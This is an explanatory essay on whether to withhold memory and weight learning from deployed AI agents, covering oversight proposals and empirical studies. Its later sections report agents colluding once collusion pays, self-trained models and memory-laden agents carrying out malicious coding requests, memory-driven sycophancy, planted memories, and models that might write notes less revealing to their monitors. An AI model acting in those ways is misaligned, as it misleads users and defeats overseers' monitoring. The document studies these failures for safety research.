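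Memory and learning can be more or less bounded and more or less legible, and one property doesn't guarantee the other. A 200-line file of notes is bounded and legible. A small set of trainable weights attached to a frozen model may be fairly bounded but hard to read. Unrestricted changes to all the weights are unbounded and, with current methods, mostly opaque.

Subramani and Arike are much less worried about bounded, legible updates because people can see a problem and reverse it. If an agent concludes that kindness outranks honesty and saves this as text, a monitor can find the sentence and detect whether it appears in many copies of the agent. Safety filtering is also easier, because the filter can check what the agent kept instead of everything it saw.

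Readable memory may help with oversight. Some companies remove a model's reasoning from the context window after it answers, so a model later asked to explain itself may lack the information it needs. An honest agent with a record of its past actions could explain them better.

According to the post, this restriction may not hold everywhere. Some of the hardest research may need unbounded weight learning, and how far text can replace that learning also depends on cost. If open-weight agents with unbounded updates were much more capable, other companies would have a reason to release their own. They might instead keep such agents for internal use and a few trusted partners. This would protect the public from the risks of using the agents directly, but the developers would still be relying on systems they couldn't fully read.

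### How the proposed limits would work

Text memory mainly needs a readable store and a reliable way to delete from it. Learning that updates a model's weights needs more controls, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

One such limit is a drift bound. The developer measures how far the current model has moved from the tested one, and a large enough change automatically triggers a new evaluation. The comparison has to be with the original tested model, not the previous update. If a model's refusal rate falls by 0.2 percentage points at each update, no single change looks alarming, but after ten updates the rate has fallen by two points.

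An update log records the interactions a model learned from after release. If the model later causes harm, investigators can search the log for the interactions responsible. The log doesn't prevent the harm, and it may not show what the model learned from each interaction.

Another proposal is to separate the parts of a model that learn from stable parts that would produce its safety behaviour. At present the same weights do both. Even with a separation, a frozen safety mechanism could stop working if the learning parts no longer passed it the right information. The Initiative compares checking for this failure to checking that a car's brakes are still connected to its wheels. If researchers knew that 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check those features after every batch of updates, perhaps before behaviour changed. But current methods for finding such features assume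 that the model is not changing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest gated adaptation, which stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where its developers can reliably predict its behaviour. If predictions were reliable for 100 sessions, for example, learning would stop there until someone retested the system. A gate can also apply to individual updates. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a system that withholds each update until a monitor has approved the output, so the model never learns from behaviour the monitor rejected.

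Pacchiardi and colleagues would add circuit-breakers, which pause learning or roll it back when a monitor detects trouble. Rolling back requires saved copies of the model and a person or system that notices the problem. It can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

Regular snapshots look like the most practical way to limit learning shared by all users. A company lets an internal system keep learning, periodically freezes a copy, tests it and releases it to replace the last one. This resembles Drexler's pooled learning and Cursor's release cycle, except that the release date depends on how long thorough tests take. The programmer who wants her dates written day first would still need a stored note, as she would with Composer.

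Wilf-Townsend asks whether regulators could allow some kinds of learned change and forbid others, as they try to do when they approve change plans for medical devices in advance. The answer depends partly on whether anyone can measure the changes.

### What a drift bound can detect

Suppose a tested model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and its developer wants to know if that falls to 97%. The developer runs 1,000 test prompts after an update. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the result, is:

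√(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points

Suppose a model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 98% to 97%. In a test of 1,000 such requests, the unchanged model would answer about 20 and the weakened model about 30. That difference is only about 2.3 standard errors, even if the developer knows the original rate exactly. If 29 or more answers trigger an alarm, the unchanged model will trigger it about 3% of the time, and the test will miss the weakened model about 40% of the time.

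Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. That is practical for one shared model. But if a million users each have a separately learned copy, one round of 1,000-prompt tests takes a billion prompts and produces around 30,000 false alarms even if none of the copies has changed. Wilf-Townsend points out that monitoring each person's copy could also raise privacy concerns.

A test of refusals measures only one behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a developer that rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style in a model and found that the model talked about goblins more often. A test of refusals would have missed that side effect and could miss more serious ones.

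### Testing where a system could go

Because nobody can fully retest every copy after every update, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing trajectories, meaning how behaviour changes with experience. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long series of sessions in a controlled test environment. Some sessions would follow a script, some would use simulated users who react to the system, and some would let the system choose what to do next. At intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and test each copy's abilities and behaviour.

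The results would then serve as training data for a monitor that forecasts how a system will behave later, given its current state and the interactions to come, and how uncertain that forecast is. After release, the monitor could warn that a copy was heading towards harmful behaviour, or that someone seemed to be steering it there. Researchers have already built a small example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour will shift as evidence builds up within a session.

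Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that learning systems may be chaotic, like the weather. In a chaotic system, a small initial gap *d*₀ between two copies grows to roughly *d*₀e^(λ*t*) after *t* sessions, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If the gap doubles each session, a gap of one-thousandth of the possible range grows to the whole range after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions. Random variation in the system's outputs doesn't remove the problem.

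The other objection is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. An assistant might save a note that its user likes blunt answers, give blunt answers, and read the user's blunt replies as confirmation. Sandbox testing may never reach the worst of these patterns. If one history in 100,000 leads to a dangerous pattern, a test of 10,000 histories has about a 90% chance of missing it. Among a million users, about ten copies would still develop the pattern, and an attacker could deliberately search for a history that produces it.

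Both problems are easier to prove than to rule out. One pair of diverging copies can demonstrate chaos, and one copy that settles into a new pattern proves that the pattern exists. To rule out either problem, evaluators would need a guarantee about every state the system could reach.

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that the frequency of these problems is an empirical question, and that developers can design systems to avoid them. They recommend starting trajectory tests on today's products and using the results to choose better learning methods. One candidate is a contractive update rule, which makes the gap between two copies shrink when they have the same experiences. If each session multiplies the gap by 0.9, only about 12% of it remains after 20 sessions. This makes the system easier to predict, but the effect of a user's correction would fade at the same rate unless the user repeated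 it. A strongly contractive system may therefore be predictable largely because it forgets what it has learned.

They also consider the view that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors, and answer that nobody can tell whether this is true without the evidence they propose to collect. This is a good reason to do the research but a weaker one to release a system that changes its own weights in the meantime, particularly since they acknowledge that developers would be free not to adopt these safeguards. Stored notes could also trap an assistant in a bad pattern, but its user could delete them and start again from the tested model.

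## The case against withholding

People who oppose withholding claim that bounded systems can't do the hardest work, that agents will outcompete them because customers find agents more useful, and that withholding could make AI more dangerous. These claims often appear together, but each could be true without the others. Customers might prefer an agent that books a trip to a tool that suggests one, even if both could plan the trip equally well. If inventing a new science required a system that can learn, withholding would mean giving up that science, but it might still be worth it.

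### Whether bounded services can do the hardest work

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, Ngo presents a dilemma for the plan to replace one general agent with many bounded services. It is hard to ensure that each service is safe if they are powerful, and hard to combine them into something that can compete with a single agent if they are weak.

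Ngo thinks weak services would struggle because many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would form such an impression and pass it to another that writes essays. He accepts that an advanced system may have parts, but doubts it could compete if people had to define or even understand them, because systems that learned their own internal organisation were already beating hand-built designs on much simpler tasks.

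Ngo also argued that many services would need the same basic abilities, so it would be more efficient to put them in one system. Language models have largely confirmed this, as Drexler conceded. His answer is that a general model can still fill narrow roles, so one model can have all these abilities without being a single lasting agent. For example, a company can give the same frozen model one set of instructions for translating contracts and another for checking the translations, and neither session needs a lasting goal.

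The service that coordinates the others is a harder problem for Drexler. Suppose a company uses AI services to build a factory. One chooses the site, another applies for permits and another orders the machines. If a permit is late nine months in, the coordinating service has to notice that the machines will arrive before the building is ready. Ngo argues that this coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world and episodes long enough to carry out and monitor a complex plan. A coordinator with its own goal could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

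Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too. If so, they would still disagree about how well the resulting system could compete. Drexler does compare such systems to organisations, where people in different roles achieve together what none could alone. He thinks a single opaque system would need the same division of labour but would hide it. A written project plan could record much of what the coordinator needs to know from month to month. But that plan is a form of stored memory, and a nine-month project is far longer than the short episodes that limit how far ahead an agent plans.

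Ngo's main objection is that unified agents would eventually overtake a superintelligent system made of services, though he thinks such a system would be much less likely than a unified agent to cause a catastrophe. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that dividing a system into services avoids the safety problem. In his reply to Drexler, he expects that either the services will lack what makes intelligence powerful, and so won't matter much, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to raise the whole problem of giving an AI safe aims.

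Drexler would make collusion harder without relying on weak components. Systems with different knowledge and roles would compete to propose solutions, while others that remember nothing of earlier rounds would look for flaws. This doesn't help if the same training gives them all the same blind spot, so developers would have to train or instruct them differently, which Drexler thinks is easy with language models. His approach doesn't resolve Soares's worry about what a single powerful component might do.

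### Whether new fields require new weights

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises an objection specific to learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes him on open-ended continual learning, his term for the process by which people since 30,000 BC have invented new fields and then further fields that build on them. He believes that language models can't do this at all. If they can, he still expects it would require changing their weights, because no amount of text in a context window would be enough.

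Byrnes offers a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices, from a model's training text. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the context window and ask the model to solve problems that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

Byrnes's reason is that a model writes one token at a time, and for each token it processes the context through a fixed number of layers. To understand eigenvectors, it first has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. Each idea uses up some of the layers, and the weights don't change between tokens. A student's brain changes as she studies, so an idea that was difficult on Monday can be her starting point on Friday. Byrnes thinks the model's own notes wouldn't solve this, because they would use terms that the model still has to work out from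 scratch each time.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that understanding might build up over a long written explanation because each token a model writes carries some of the result of a full pass back to the first layer. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers pick up quickly. The commenter agreed that models were bad at this, but thought that automating AI research might not require it, since the fields involved are already in the training data. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

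Other researchers also see limits to context windows. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses structural limits on how far longer contexts can extend a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* notes that a model can become incoherent on inputs well short of its official maximum. It also suggests that a model might use a dense, learned record of past work, which would hold tacit knowledge much better than a written summary. Such a record could reduce the need to change the weights, but people would not be able to read it.

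Even if Byrnes is right, a developer could let a model learn in-house and release only frozen snapshots. His argument is therefore much stronger against banning weight learning everywhere than against withholding it from released products.

In 2023 Drexler attributed the appeal of powerful unified agents to inertia, bragging rights and a habit of imagining machines as people. He still expected developers to build them, so the question is how strong the pressure to do so is and whether it comes from habit or a real advantage.

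### Why agents might replace tools

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agent AIs have a real advantage over tool AIs. A tool AI works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, as Google Maps does when it displays a route, while an agent AI acts for itself. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, described both as programs that first calculate the best action, which the tool then displays and the agent carries out. Karnofsky meant this to reassure, but it also means that someone can turn a tool into an agent by replacing the display step.

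Gwern uses Amdahl's law to argue that faster AI increases the economic pressure to remove human checks. Under this law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a task takes ten minutes, nine for an AI and one for the person who checks its work. Removing the person would save only 10% of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster and the check still takes a minute, the whole task takes 1.09 minutes. Removing the person would then save 92% of the time, making the process about 12 times faster.

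The check can also become less useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Ngo expects something similar in business. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive and may end up with a system told only to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

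The tool's own advice could also lead its user to give it autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its user's resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Gwern's more unusual claim is that acting makes a system more intelligent. He counts any choice as an action, including choices a system makes about its own computation and training:

- While computing an answer, a system can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep working and when to consult an outside memory.
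- During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how much to change its weights after each one.
- It can ask for the new data that would teach it most.
- It can search for better designs for neural networks, including its own successors.
- It can try things in the world and learn from the results.

A system that chooses its own data can learn from far less of it. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need about a thousand tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it will need about ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

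Learning by trial and error can matter even more. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of random movements contains no successes to learn from, but an arm that repeats and adjusts its best attempt can improve. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

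Gwern adds a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool where action is useless and better where action helps, because an agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. The proof also compares only how well the two could perform, so it doesn't rule out an agent deleting a folder that it could have left alone.

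### How the argument has held up

Later developments support the economic step best. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, claims that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The always-on assistants now on sale fit that claim. But commercial pressure needn't lead to complete autonomy. One commenter on Gwern's argument worked in high-frequency trading, Gwern's example of people slowing machines down. The commenter thought the industry had some of the most autonomous AI in use, but said firms tightly restrict what the programs can do.

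The evidence that agency makes AI systems more intelligent is mixed. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which supports Drexler's view that learning can be separated from action. One critic of Gwern expects companies to use agents, but thinks large models trained on fixed data will do most of the intellectual work within those agents. Gwern replies that people wrote the text while pursuing goals, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate agents.

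Since then, learning through action has become more important. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), Samuel Knoche describes how models trained by reinforcement learning from late 2024 improved substantially on what pretraining had achieved. Many people credit that training with faster growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Reasoning models also spend more computation on harder problems, as Gwern expected. Gwern's prediction about design looks weaker so far. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who forecast in 2019 that automated search would replace hand-made training and design tricks within ten years. Most language models are still transformers, a design published in 2017.

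The main weakness in Gwern's argument is his broad use of "action". Choosing which part of a sentence to concentrate on is very different from spending someone's money. Nearly all the gains in intelligence he describes come from choices made inside a calculation or during training. A developer could train a model by letting it act in simulated offices, then freeze it and release it with a rule that a person must approve each step. The case for autonomy after release therefore depends mostly on the economic argument.

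Usefulness has also favoured stored memory, which is now standard in the leading assistants. Some engineers had expected commercial systems to avoid it, since software that keeps no state is easier to test and repair. A sceptic who mostly accepted this thought personal assistants might be an exception, because people would want them to remember earlier conversations. Learning by updating weights hasn't become standard, partly because of cost. Knoche points out that companies save money by serving many users at once from one set of weights, which they couldn't do if every user had a different set.

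### How memory might make AI safer

The argument that withholding could reduce safety is mainly about memory. If an agent keeps notes in ordinary language, a monitor can compare the agent's current reasoning with weeks of those notes. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because those choices are harder to fake. For example, a company's purchasing agent might always justify its orders by price while filling its notes with the names of managers who approve orders without reading them.

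Inspecting a model's notes only helps as long as people can understand them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write useful memories, with a penalty for length so that the memories fit in the context window. It acknowledges that this could push a model towards writing notes too dense to read easily. A model might also learn that people inspect its notes, which would make what it chooses to record weaker evidence of its values.

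Memory allows fuller self-reports, which could also help with confession training. This training teaches a model to admit to bad behaviour, and a model can't confess to something it doesn't remember doing. However, a dishonest agent could use the same record to make better excuses, which is close to DeChant's worry about deception.

Continual learning might let developers correct failures quickly. Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices starts sending customers' bank details to suppliers. If the model is frozen, the company can add a warning to its instructions, but the underlying tendency stays until the next version. If the model can keep learning, the developer could give it extra training that day. Subramani and Arike think this might be a more robust fix, but they aren't sure that methods which teach new skills will also teach better conduct. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework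 for deploying language models, points out that stored notes already allow quick correction of facts and preferences without retraining.

Because a learning model is easy to change, it is also exposed to tampering and drift, as *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns. A developer who wants to correct it quickly therefore has to control who can make corrections.

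The same commenter suggested that a system with lasting memory could make commitments and deals. Researchers might promise an AI system something it values in return for reporting its own misconduct. A system that forgets the promise can't plan around it or notice whether the researchers kept it. But whoever controls the memory could insert a promise that nobody made, so the system would need a way to check that a remembered promise was real. Memory would also help AI systems keep agreements with one another, which is why Drexler wants critics that forget.

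### The overhang argument

Withholding could also cause problems later. If developers withhold one property while a system's other abilities grow, the property may eventually arrive all at once, in systems far more capable than any that people have used it with. Researchers call such a gap an overhang, a term more familiar from hardware, where spare computing power can accumulate until better software suddenly uses it.

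*LLMs as a planning overhang* (2024) applies the idea to autonomy. Language models became good at planning and forecasting before they pursued goals of their own. An agent built later can consult those models, so it may be dangerous from the start, whereas people once expected the first AI agents to be weak, with about as much influence as a person who was bad at planning. If other abilities doubled every year, for example, delaying agents by four years would make the first ones sixteen times as capable. The post concludes that it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planning tools, because researchers will build agents anyway.

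Knoche uses the same word for a narrower claim about techniques. He argues that weight learning may be closer than most people assume. A few new methods might let a model move what it learns in its context window into its weights. He doesn't argue that restraint is dangerous or that companies should release learning systems sooner.

His evidence includes an experiment in which a model learned two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in its context. An ordinary model lost much of the first language when it learned the second. Researchers then added parts that update their own weights at different speeds, and the version with three such levels kept almost all of the first language. If methods like this work in much larger models, abilities could jump even if nobody had withheld anything as a policy.

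The best reply to the overhang argument is that developers can study a property such as memory without selling products that have it. They could run learning agents in test environments, compare them with frozen ones, and then release them in stages, beginning with a few users and minor tasks. This wouldn't completely replace public experience, since a few hundred testers can't produce the range of situations that millions of customers do. But early release may not teach people what they need to know either, because studying agents that aren't capable enough to hide their mistakes reveals little about how to catch agents that are.

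The value of withholding also depends on how it ends. The delay would be useful if developers withheld a property, such as memory, until they had better safety methods. But if a rival released it first, people would encounter it in a very capable system with little preparation, and with even less if the policy had discouraged research as well as sales.

The risk of an overhang is probably smallest for stored memory, which ordinary users have had since 2024. People are now gaining experience with agents too, through autonomous assistants. The risk is greatest for weight learning, because models have become very capable without it and, as Knoche notes, much safety research assumes that their weights will stay frozen.

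## Whether memory and learning after release make systems less safe

Withholding memory and learning can make AI safer only if systems that have them are more dangerous. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by comparing systems with and without them, or the same system before and after it gained experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range of tests. It uses "misevolution" for cases where a system changes itself to work better and becomes less safe as a side effect, with no attacker involved. It tests changes to a model's weights separately from changes to its stored memory.

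### Learning that changes the weights

For the weight tests, Shao and colleagues used models that had already trained themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from trying to solve them. They gave harmful requests to four of these models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, and to their versions from before the self-training. They made similar comparisons for a 70-billion-weight agent that had trained on planning tasks and for a smaller agent that operates a computer.

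All the models became less safe. The computer agent had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after self-training it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. When the researchers ran 200 steps of Absolute Zero training themselves and tested the model every ten steps, its safety declined gradually, even when the invented problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

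These results show that further training eroded safety, but not that learning from experience is worse than other training. Showing that would require a comparison model given the same amount of training on tasks chosen by people. Some of the starting models were base models, which normally have not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. None of the models learned from customers, so the tests are closer to a company letting a model train itself in-house than to a product that learns while customers use it.

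*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a product by training an agent on conversations with simulated users. A second model reads each user's reply and rates the agent's last action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the user writes something like "you should have checked the file first", the second model also turns this into a hint, and training moves the agent towards what it would have written had it seen the hint first. The agent adapted to individual users' preferences within about 10.3 sessions, faster than methods that stored memories or skills.

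One simulated user was the student who wanted homework help without obvious signs of AI. Nobody attacked the system and it didn't malfunction, but a better assistant for this user was one that hid the source of the work better. Wang and colleagues measured how efficiently the agent learned, so we can't tell from their result whether it became more willing to conceal things elsewhere. A follow-up could give the trained agent an unrelated office job, ask it which parts of a report it had written, and compare its answers with the original model's.

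The best-known public case of a system learning from users is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016. Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations, but Microsoft withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Some of those posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, so the case is better evidence of how quickly people will try to corrupt a learning system than of what such a system learns.

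### Learning that stays in stored memory

Later work has followed up Shao and colleagues' memory results much more than their weight results. Their main memory test used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-weight model. The agent went through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context window. It refused 159 requests (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. The number it carried out successfully rose from one to 33.

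The weights were identical in both conditions, so the added text must have caused the difference. An instruction to treat memories as references and make an independent decision brought refusals back up to 66.9%. But the researchers did not compare the strategies with an equally long text about something else. The agent may have learned to prioritize finishing the job, or a context full of coding advice may have made it more likely to write code.

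In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models short work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and the ratings they had earned, and suggested a shortcut that was wrong for the next case. One medical assistant, whose history favoured reassurance, told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without a history. The researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, so the test measures how easily a bad history can mislead a model, not how often an assistant would build one up.

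A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service tested whether a bad history could form by itself. The agent behaved well until it refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. Safety had declined slowly in the weight tests, but here one rewarded mistake was enough to cause the drop. This was a single scenario, with only ten test questions at each check.

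### Comparing the same agent with and without its memory

An agent may make more mistakes over time because its work gets harder, not because it remembers more. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated with or without memory because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the collapse approached.

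They solved the problem by keeping the test questions fixed. They built a memory from the first 200 interactions, asked 40 questions without letting the agent save anything, extended the memory to 400 interactions, and asked the same 40 again. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the agent's reply was unsafe, the same model without memory gave a safe reply, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record.

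Besides Enron, they tested a simulated medical practice and university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 interactions. No attacker was involved. In most of the eight memory designs, violations increased with the amount stored. In the two simulations, designs that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent exchanges stayed at around 10% to 20%. Shuffling the order of the interactions changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove it.

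The errors were often mundane. One assistant used an old postcode even though the current email contained a correction. Another read that two employees would receive £15,000 and £25,000 in severance pay, stored this as a range for European staff, and then promised a third employee £20,000.

These rates don't show how often an ordinary office would have such problems, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues drew some of their questions from cases where at least one design had already failed in a pilot. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates with the same upward trend. Their measure also counts only the harm that memory causes. If a stored note about an allergy stopped an assistant from giving dangerous advice, the score would not improve. Withholding patient records from an assistant prevents it from leaking them, but also leaves it unable to answer questions that depend on them.

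The content of an agent's memory may matter more than whether it has one. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, compared memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, with neutral memories. An assistant that remembers its user's thrift might, for example, choose the cheapest backup settings for a company's legal records. Across eight models, agents chose worse settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 with personality memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The researchers had repeatedly refined the 105 scenarios to expose the problem, so these figures also come from a stress test.

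### When experience rewards breaking a rule

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that agents can abandon rules they learned in training once breaking those rules earns them rewards. They call this self-evolution, but the agents' weights never change. After each round, software adds the agent's action and its reward to the next prompt.

In their first experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether agents that had seen a few easy maths problems without needing a coding tool would also skip the tool on hard ones. An agent lost 0.7 points if it used the tool and 0.2 if it reasoned alone. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one, so skipping it on easy problems was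 usually sensible. Two versions of the model had extra training in using the tool, by methods called DPO and GRPO.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

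The versions with extra training started out more accurate than the ordinary Qwen model, but five examples were enough to erase that advantage, and they ended up slightly less accurate. The decline was uneven, however. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, did worst after two easy problems. Skipping a tool is also only a proxy for breaking a safety rule.

A second experiment was closer to real misconduct. Eight agents chose whether to collude and could see the others' choices from earlier rounds. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. The other agents' capital didn't change. When four colluders were needed for success, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO.

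Over the next rounds, collusion spread when the threshold was two or four colluders, because early successes encouraged the other agents. In one run it went from five agents to seven and then to all eight. When the threshold was six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The shared history made agents follow whatever had worked, whether that was good or bad conduct.

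The paper's third experiment partly contradicts its claim that training offers little protection. In a bargaining game, agents had to push a number up or down according to their assigned role. Over six rounds, the ordinary models increasingly broke role, while the DPO-trained model's violations stayed low throughout. Training seems to offer protection in some settings, but nobody yet knows which ones.

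### Memory of a user and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A model that has more information about its user has more to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and collected an average of 90 queries from each. They then had five models give personal advice with and without this history, and measured how often the models avoided telling users they were in the wrong.

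A short memory profile of the user raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but having the full conversations raised its agreement by 25%. Neither significantly changed GPT-5.1's agreement. An invented conversation alone raised Gemini's agreement by 9% and Llama's by 15%, so some of the effect did not depend on information about the user. The study used a small sample of students, but their conversations were real, which is rare in this research.

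Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether the problem comes from the memory or from the conversation behind it. They generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, and later asked the model a related question. The model saw either the whole earlier conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any background switched to the user's mistaken answer.

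The memory systems made all five models more sycophantic than the full conversation did, especially on moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases with the full conversation and 40.2% with a memory system called Mem0. This is probably because Mem0 stored the user's view but usually left out any objection the assistant had made to it. On moral questions, it kept an average of 1.3 short notes per conversation, mostly about what the user had said.

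The same mechanism could also help. When the user's belief was correct, the memory systems led the model to correct 72% to 87% of its wrong answers to moral questions. When the user had admitted their mistake during the conversation, Mem0's sycophancy rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

Bensal and colleagues then replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of similar length that covered both sides of the conversation. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model's recall of facts improved slightly. They conclude that the problem is how current systems extract memories, not memory itself. This is mostly convincing, although 12.8% is still about twice the rate when the model is given the full conversation. They also expect their summaries to work less well as a user's history grows, because the method has no way to reconcile new information with old.

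### Planted memories

An attacker can also put false records into an agent's memory. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such tampering, cites several experiments in which planted memories affected later sessions, with high success rates against leading agents. Some had no visible effect until then. Ordinary safety filters often miss planted memories because they check individual prompts and replies, while the cause is a record stored on an earlier day.

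These experiments measure the effects of attacks but not their frequency. Persistence clearly makes a successful attack worse, though. When someone deceives a stateless assistant, the damage to its behaviour ends with the session. But if an assistant with memory stores a false record, handles ten sessions a day, and its owner finds the record after a month, the record may have influenced 300 sessions. Avoiding this is one of the clearest safety advantages of withholding memory, and it applies even if the agent's values don't change.

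### What happens in long sessions

Safeguards can weaken within a single session, even when a system carries nothing over to the next. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. Pacchiardi and colleagues list weakening safeguards among the failures that already occur within a session, and consider it similarly plausible that these failures will occur with stored memory and with learning that updates the model's weights.

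*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up, so the amount of text may not be the main cause. The survey also warns that an agent that compresses its history to save space may drop a safety rule given at the start of the task, because the rule seems irrelevant until the agent is about to break it.

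*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports simulations in which agents that kept learning behaved noticeably differently after about 1,000 interactions. It treats this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, since real experience may be more or less varied than simulated experience. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that agents' behaviour can drift even when their weights don't change, because their earlier outputs, including those in shared memory, shape their later ones.

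Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran a second experiment to help separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content. They gave coding agents 20 routine tasks, each with a note the agent had saved earlier that would expose a password if followed carelessly. The researchers kept this note the same and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. Violations rose with the amount of text in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's violations reached two of the 20 tasks on one platform and six on the other, and no agent pointed out the danger. The agents may have lost track of their safety instructions, but the extra notes were all about software, including settings and services, so the agents may also have become used to handling sensitive files.

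### How much each one contributes

No experiment measures the effects of stored memory, learning through weight updates, and session length on the same scale. Memory and session length are especially hard to separate because stored memory affects a model only when software puts it into the context window. The experiments by Han and colleagues are therefore as much about learning within a session as about lasting memory.

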